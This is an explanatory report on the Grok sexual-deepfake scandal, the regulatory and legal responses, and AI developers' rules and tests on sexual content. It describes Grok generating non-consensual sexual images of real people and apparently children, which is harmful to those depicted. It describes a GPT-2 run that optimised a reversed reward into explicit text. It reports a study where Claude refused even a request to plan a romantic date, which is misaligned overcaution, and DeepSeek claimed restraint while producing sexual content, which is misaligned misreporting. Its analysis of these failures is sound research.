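The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. It reports the results of an inquiry under Canada's privacy law. People could use Grok through its own app and website, inside the social network X, or by addressing the @Grok account in a public discussion. The account replied in the same discussion, so a sexual picture could appear directly beneath the photograph that the person had posted.

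The @Grok account had been able to alter photographs since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people. Within days users were asking for images of real women, and some children, in sexual clothing or poses. The companies say they learned of this on 28 December. On 8 January 2026 xAI limited @Grok's image tools to paying subscribers and blocked sexual deepfakes of identifiable people there. It extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

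xAI already had filters on requests and images, and used lists of known abuse images. But its privacy assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a low risk, and had not examined the @Grok account separately because the account used the same technology as the app. The Privacy Commissioner thought this a mistake, since the account published its pictures to everyone in the discussion. By then xAI had spent most of 2025 with only two or three people on Grok's safety team, according to documents reported by *The Washington Post*.

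Downloads of Grok rose during the scandal. The *Post* cited an estimate from the analytics company Sensor Tower that the daily average was 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. Some people probably downloaded the app for the sexual images, but others may have been curious about the news, and the figure doesn't measure how many kept it.

### Estimating the number of images

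X never published a total. Researchers could count the public pictures from @Grok, but pictures people made in the app or on the website stayed private unless someone shared the link. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful pictures made there.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that @Grok had posted. Software judged about 65% of them to be sexual, which implies 3 million in total. It also found 101 sexual images that appeared to show children. Scaling up gives the widely quoted 23,000:

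101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000 based on chance alone, and mistakes in judging ages would add to the uncertainty. Other counts came from the researcher Genevieve Oh, *The New York Times* and the European group AI Forensics.

| Source | Images examined | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | One day of @Grok's posts | 5–6 January | About 6,700 sexual images an hour |
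| *The New York Times* | About 4.4 million | Late December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexual images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000, scaled up to 4.6 million | 29 December–8 January | About 3 million sexual images, 23,000 of them of children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | More than half showed people in minimal clothing |

The CCDH total works out to about 11,000 images an hour, well above Oh's figure. Definitions explain part of the gap, as CCDH included people in swimwear and underwear. It also did not examine users' requests, so some of the estimated 3 million sexual images may show invented people, or people who asked for pictures of themselves. Nobody knows how many lacked consent, but even one in ten would be 300,000 in 11 days.

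The restrictions greatly reduced the share of public images showing people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics found such images in close to 10% of its sample on 13 and 14 January, down from over half. X reported a smaller drop, of about half, in "unwanted sexual content violations", but did not give the starting total.

### What regulators decided

Canada's commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the first to reach a decision, finding in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's personal information without valid consent and by using it for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies argued that users were responsible for what they generated. Dufresne answered that the companies had built the tool, run it for profit and collected the photographs that went into it. The same disagreement is part of the American dispute over whether Section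 230 protects AI output.

Dufresne recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused but accepted other recommendations, including annual outside audits. BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not force them to stop, because Canadian law gives him no power to issue fines or binding orders.

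The same week, *WIRED* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that SpaceX, which now owns both companies, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in a document for its stock-market listing.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X over Grok sexual deepfakes in January 2026. X pointed to a warning that it would punish anyone who used Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X, and X changed its systems. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that by October the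 inquiry had entered the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. Ofcom had still not ruled in early December.

In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, acknowledged to members of parliament that the regulator had known little in advance: "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know; it just appeared."

The European Commission's inquiry under the Digital Services Act was also unfinished. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X's three reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that Europe already had a law that should have prevented the scandal. Her argument is persuasive for X, but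 the Act's strictest duties do not apply to small websites that only make fake nude images of people.

### Laws on images and laws on tools

Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fakes in July 2019, days after DeepNude appeared, and many other states followed. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

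Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil-liberties groups object that services rushing to meet the deadline will delete lawful images, and that the law gives the people who posted them no right of appeal. For victims, the deadline is a clear improvement on writing to a website for months. But the 48 hours begin only after the image has been published and the victim has found it, and the Act does not ban the tools used to make these images.

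In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became a crime in January 2024, and making or requesting one became a crime in February 2026. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would also ban undressing tools, and it used its Crime and Policing Bill to do so. The offence concerns tools designed for that purpose, so it may not cover a general chatbot such as Grok. Platforms have separate duties, and in September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images.

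The European Union's wider ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an addition to the AI Act. It applies to lifelike pictures, videos and sound recordings that expose a recognisable person's intimate parts or depict them in a sexual act, unless they have explicitly agreed (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban also affects general image generators, because companies may not offer a system in the EU without adequate safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

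The European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said in October that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, quotes research that found sexual deepfakes of 147 politicians in Europe, 138 of them women.

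National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that victims can also go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps out of app stores, search results and social networks. These companies are easier for regulators to reach than an anonymous website, and many users find the apps through them.

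NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), citing research for the Green group, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU that afternoon. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, but the traffic figures suggest it will be hard to enforce. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, only about 6 million of them from the EU. A site that blocked every EU visitor would comply with the law and keep most of its audience. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024, he counted 200 million visits in six months, or about 33 million a month.

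## How AI developers set their rules on sexual content

American law generally permits sexual stories about fictional adults, written for adults who ask for them, so each AI company decides whether its chatbot will write them. Laws on deepfakes protect real people from pictures they never agreed to and don't cover this kind of fiction.

### The sign error

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model behind the first popular version of AI Dungeon, to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People compared several continuations and chose the best, and a second model learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then practised against that second model. For each prompt *x* and continuation *y*, training pushed it to maximise:

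*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r* is the predicted human rating, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, and *ρ* is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting from ordinary English, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, a model tends to produce nonsense that scores well.

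During one run, a code change reversed the sign of the rating, *r*. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty for unnatural English. The model was therefore maximising −*r* minus the usual penalty, which meant writing fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. Because raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, the model soon wrote only those, however innocent the opening.

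The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line. The accident shows that by 2019 OpenAI was asking its raters to mark down explicit text, well before it had published any rules for a chatbot. It isn't evidence of what GPT-2 would have written without this training, because the model was following the ratings in reverse.

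### Turning sexual content into a category

OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models after its product safety team discovered players' sexual stories in AI Dungeon, according to Steven Adler, who led the team at the time. He wrote in *The New York Times* in October 2025 that the company argued for months over how much freedom to allow before it imposed the ban.

A ban on this scale needs software to enforce it. In August 2022, OpenAI gave its customers a free classifier that sorted text into seven categories, two of them sexual. The first covered material "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or to promote sexual services, excluding sex education and wellness. The second covered any sexual content that included someone under 18.

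The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for every category, and customers choose which scores to act on. A homework app might block anything above 0.2 for sexual content, while a service for novelists might block only scores above 0.9. The definition depends on the writer's intent, which the classifier has to infer from the text alone. A leaflet about breast cancer and a sex scene may share many words, so the classifier has to learn the difference from training examples that people have labeled.

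Some earlier filters did not try to make this distinction. In 2019, Google researchers compiled C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, and removed every page that contained any word on a public list of about 400 obscene terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the removed pages in 2021 and found that the filter was especially likely to remove pages mentioning sexual orientation. In their samples of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", between a fifth and two-fifths were neither offensive nor sexual.

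Newer classifiers can take a written policy as input each time they run, so a developer can change the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI released an open-weight classifier of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025. When OpenAI later published teen-safety policies for the model, it warned that such classifiers "depend on clear definitions" of the content they are meant to detect, and that developers find such definitions hard to write.

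OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, now routinely cover sexual content. In tests of its voice models using invented prompts designed to cause trouble, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for sexual content, compared with 0.76 for the older voice mode. The tests also covered hate, self-harm, gore and personal data.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 banned "adult content", including erotic chat and pornography, and reused the classifier's definition. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The draft barred models from producing erotica, extreme gore and other material unsuitable for a professional setting. But in a note beside the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts", and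 asked what users and society expected.

The version of February 2025 replaced the general ban with three tiers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarises them.

1. Prohibited content is limited to sexual content involving minors. A model must not produce it or even transform it, for instance by translating a passage that the user supplies.
2. Restricted content covers dangerous information and sensitive personal data. A model may transform what the user supplies but should not add to it.
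3. Sensitive content includes erotica and gore. A model may produce it in suitable contexts, such as fiction, science or news, and may transform it.

The looser rule in principle let a novelist ask for a sex scene that the 2023 policy had ruled out, but it also caused a failure within weeks. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT had written graphic erotica for test accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI called this a bug and said it was fixing it.

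Curry (2025) reports in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* that OpenAI then added a separate section on users under 18 to its Model Spec that December. A later version of the section requires models to refuse first-person sexual role-play with a minor even if it is not explicit, which is stricter than a ban on graphic text.

### The rise and shelving of adult mode

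In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, and gave this as an example of turning down easy growth. In October he announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI was now confident it could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Deepfake Watch, a newsletter from the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, was sceptical of the company's claims to protect users and thought its record suggested that it was pursuing market share and profits instead. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company later shelved the plan.

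Users were unsure what the promise covered. In a post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a member of OpenAI's community forum complained that ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content, and asked what counted as erotica. ChatGPT's answer was poor evidence of the company's plans, since models usually have no information about decisions made after their training. The question about erotica was reasonable, because OpenAI had not published a definition for the new mode.

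OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. According to The Next Web, engineers had trouble retraining models that had learned to avoid writing about sex. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers found difficult to filter out. This may be because collections of erotica often contain such scenes.

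OpenAI's outside advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments with serious effects on mental health, and one said ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". The company was already facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

Adult mode also depended on age prediction, which estimates from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. OpenAI's system uses the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, the subjects they discuss and the age they give. LLMBase's *OpenAI Teen Safety Framework Balances Privacy Protection with Age-Based Content Controls* (2025) describes that September's plan to apply the teen restrictions whenever the prediction was uncertain. In internal tests, the system made mistakes about 10% of the time.

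That figure combines two errors with very different consequences. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors, and it misjudges 10% of each group. It treats 90 adults as minors and ten minors as adults. The adults can complain and show identification, but the minors have no reason to correct the mistake. A more cautious setting might let through only three minors but restrict perhaps 250 adults. If one in 20 of a service's billion users were a minor, a 10% error rate would give 5 million minors access to erotica.

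Some employees asked what erotic chat had to do with OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Two people told the *Financial Times* that investors thought adult mode put the company's reputation at risk for "relatively small upside". On 25 March 2026 the newspaper reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it would first do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment.

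The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. This is hard to establish from unnamed sources, especially as OpenAI was cutting other consumer products and had announced that same week that it would close Sora, its video generator. The advisers' warnings, the filtering problem and the age errors would each have been a reason to delay, and managers had little reason to keep working through them for a product with modest expected revenue.

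As of September 2026, OpenAI had not set a release date for ChatGPT's adult-content option, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and users who asked for erotica still faced the existing restrictions.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features that it applies to accounts it knows or believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that by launching it, OpenAI in effect admitted that it can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. This argument is more persuasive for features that encourage dependence than for explicit sexual content, which OpenAI was also restricting for adults.

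Twelve days earlier, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI had published its first test scores for users under 18. The table shows how often models stayed within the rules on sexual content in deliberately difficult conversations.

| Test | GPT-5.5 at launch | GPT-5.5, May | GPT-5.5, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, general rules | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
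| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Sexual content, under-18 rules | 88.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |

OpenAI built these tests from cases its models were getting wrong, so the results don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The first two rows also exclude the effect of ChatGPT's filters. Under the general rules, Sol broke the policy on sexual content in 8.6% of the hard cases, nearly three times as often as the model it replaced. The small gains under the under-18 rules were not statistically significant. Five months after Altman's team shelved adult mode, OpenAI was still working to keep graphic erotica from users, including adults, and had added another filter to do so.

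GPT-6 has had mixed results since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content. But the smaller GPT-6 models that most ChatGPT users received in October scored lower on sexual content, gore and self-harm, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). For under-18s, Luna's score on avoiding emotional dependence fell from 0.927 to 0.734.

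In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts, sent before and after the launch. The institute is a research group at Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as advertised. But the institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18, mainly because it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which it should have referred a user to crisis support. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe*, Fowler (2026), a member of the institute's staff, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and discussed self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert to the linked parent. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reported the group's call for OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

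The most important finding for adult mode is that ChatGPT never moved testers who had signed up as adults to the teen version, even after many days of use and after they said they were 13 and it acknowledged this. OpenAI's age prediction system relies partly on long-term habits, so it may work better on real teenagers than on new test accounts. But adult mode would have needed the system to catch children who lie about their age when signing up.

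### What other developers allow

The largest American developers fall into two groups. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft ban most sexual text, while Meta and xAI mainly ban particular abuses.

| Developer and document | Sexual text for adults | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy (September 2025) | Bans depictions of sex acts, fetish content and erotic chat | Applies to individuals and businesses |
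| Google, prohibited use policy (December 2024) | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification | Possible exceptions for education, documentary, science and art |
| Microsoft, code of conduct for OpenAI's models on its cloud (2024) | Bans erotic, pornographic and other explicit content | A filter rates sexual text at four levels of severity |
| Meta, rules for Llama 4 (April 2025) | No general ban | Bans sexual solicitation and supplying obscene material to minors |
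| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | No general ban | Bans pornographic likenesses of real people and the sexualisation of children |

Business models partly explain developers' rules on sexual content. Microsoft and Anthropic earn much of their AI revenue from employers, who have little use for an erotic chatbot. When Altman announced adult mode, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI, said it was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it. Llama is an open-weight model, so Meta cannot watch what people do with it, and a general ban on sexual content would be nearly impossible to enforce.

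Developers' published policies are also incomplete. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that had allowed the company's own chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Parents could not have learned this from Meta's published rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages.

Models do not always follow their developers' policies closely. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, tested four models in April and May 2025. Lai wrote 20 requests for role-play with a girlfriend called Amy, five at each of four levels, from watching a sunset together to graphic sex. Each reply received a score from 0 (a flat refusal) to 4 (a description of sexual activity).

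Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 requests, including one to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o described the sunset and politely steered away as the requests became more sexual. Gemini 2.5 Flash went along with the milder requests, gave mixed answers at the third level and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and sometimes said it would keep things respectful just before writing something sexual. One mildly suggestive request scored 0 with Claude, 1 with GPT-4o and 4 with both Gemini and DeepSeek.

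The study used only five requests at each level and scored each reply once, so a different wording or a second attempt could have changed the results. Lai also presents DeepSeek's reply to the eleventh request as explicit engagement but gives it a score of 1, which stands for a polite refusal. The broad contrast between Claude and the others is much more reliable than any single score.

All four models are now out of date. In June 2026, Novelcrafter, which makes writing software, tested newer ones on adult fiction. Its *NSFW Model Testing Details* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still avoided sexual content and that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote freely until told to be explicit. DeepSeek 4 Flash accepted most adult material but needed guidance to write detailed sex. The test was informal and the company's customers want fiction, but the models' relative strictness had changed little.

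A broader comparison from November 2025 also shows that written rules don't reliably predict how models behave. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI safety, published scores for how well models refuse requests that break common safety rules. Meta's model scored higher than Google's on "content safety", although Meta's policy is looser. This category covers violence, hate, self-harm and harm to children as well as sex. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.88, GPT-5 0.83, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0.78, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73 and Grok 4 0.51.

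### Arguments over erotica for adults

Altman argued for adult mode on grounds of autonomy. Adults may buy erotic novels, and a company that already lets them read about murder needs a reason to treat sex differently. Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, and calls its increased sexual output "probably better" on the margin. One reply is that a bookshop need not stock everything its customers may lawfully read. That is convincing while readers can go to other shops, but it would be less so if a few companies supplied nearly all writing tools and followed the same rule.

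The autonomy argument has a practical side in fiction. A novelist may need a sex scene, or a scene of abuse that no reader would find arousing, and a filter that stops the model halfway wastes the work. Developers can reply that an exception for fiction is easy to exploit, because anyone can call a request a story. The AI Dungeon players who wrote sexual content about children were also writing fiction. The Model Spec prohibits sexual content involving minors in every context and leaves the rest to be judged case by case, which requires good judgment from the model.

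Strict filters can also block questions about contraception, sexual pain or coming out. The pages missing from C4 support this concern, and AOL's banned words had a similar effect on transgender members in the 1990s. But a developer can answer health questions and still refuse erotica. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely, so needless refusals are a better argument for more accurate filters than for an adult mode.

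Another argument for permission is that a ban moves users to less careful services. For example, some of AI Dungeon's players went to NovelAI, and searches for Pornhub's rival rose when Pornhub blocked users in several states. A large company could offer erotica with better age checks and more help for users in distress. However, ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, and many of them would never have looked for an erotic chatbot elsewhere. Allowing erotica there could create more new use than it diverted from riskier services, but nobody has measured either effect.

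Children are the main reason for caution. Defenders of adult mode can answer that teenagers already find pornography easily, and that a company could require an identity document instead of guessing users' ages. That would greatly reduce errors, but users would have to trust OpenAI or a contractor with proof of their identity, alongside a record of their sexual conversations. That combination is more sensitive than the lists of names that worried Carlin's lawyers in the 1980s.

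The advisers' concern about dependence applies to adults as well. Replika's users grieved when their companions changed, and a chatbot that offers sexual conversation could be harder to leave. But the reaction to GPT-5 showed that people also become attached to chatbots that refuse it, so banning erotica does not remove the problem. OpenAI's plan to study the question before deciding is sensible, though the company has not said what result would change its position.

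The risk of abuse depends heavily on the medium. A story about invented adults has no victim like the women in Grok's pictures, which is a good reason to allow text before images. But OpenAI's engineers could not reliably keep their explicit models to lawful subjects, and users can also write stories about real people.

Investors' worries about the brand are financial and give no moral reason against erotica. They are easier to understand because sexual use seems to be a small part of general chatbot use. OpenAI, unlike a small company such as Replika, had far more to lose from a scandal than it was likely to earn from erotica.

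### Which influences are documented

People in the industry have confirmed some links between today's rules and the earlier history. Adler's account of AI Dungeon is the clearest example because he took part in the decision and names the incident that led to it. He wrote the account while arguing against adult mode, but WIRED's 2021 reporting supports the main facts.

Google's researchers filtered C4, a dataset for training language models, using a list of obscene words from Shutterstock. The stock photograph company had used the list to keep rude suggestions out of its search box. Reusing it for C4 affected how much gay and lesbian writing was in the training data.

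OpenAI and Meta have both cited film ratings as a model for age-based rules. The day after announcing adult mode, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its plan to how society treats R-rated films. Meta said the same month that the PG-13 rating would guide its AI for teenagers, which annoyed the film industry's trade association.

The one rule that every developer shares, a ban on sexual images of children, comes from the law. These images are illegal almost everywhere, and American companies must report any they find. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting them.

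The law explains much less about erotica for adults. The Next Web connects OpenAI's caution to state age-verification laws, but even with an adult mode, ChatGPT would almost certainly have stayed below the one-third threshold for sexual material in the laws modelled on Texas's. Britain exempts text-only material from its duties on companies that publish their own pornography. Australia's codes for companion chatbots are more relevant. The lawsuits over users' deaths probably mattered more than any of these laws, since OpenAI told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business. It is unclear whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output, which makes such lawsuits riskier for a developer, though OpenAI has not publicly given this as a reason for its caution.

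Pressure from banks and payment processors is well documented for Civitai, Steam and OnlyFans, but it is not among the reported reasons OpenAI shelved adult mode. OpenAI takes card payments and distributes its app through Apple, whose rules forbid pornographic apps, so it had reason to consider how payment companies and Apple would respond. It may also have been large enough to negotiate, as OnlyFans did.

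Other similarities are probably coincidences. OpenAI's decision to restrict users of uncertain age resembles the 1989 law that blocked telephone sex lines until a subscriber asked for them in writing, because both make adults take an extra step to get access. But this is an obvious way to protect children when a company can't see its customers, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had the telephone rules in mind.
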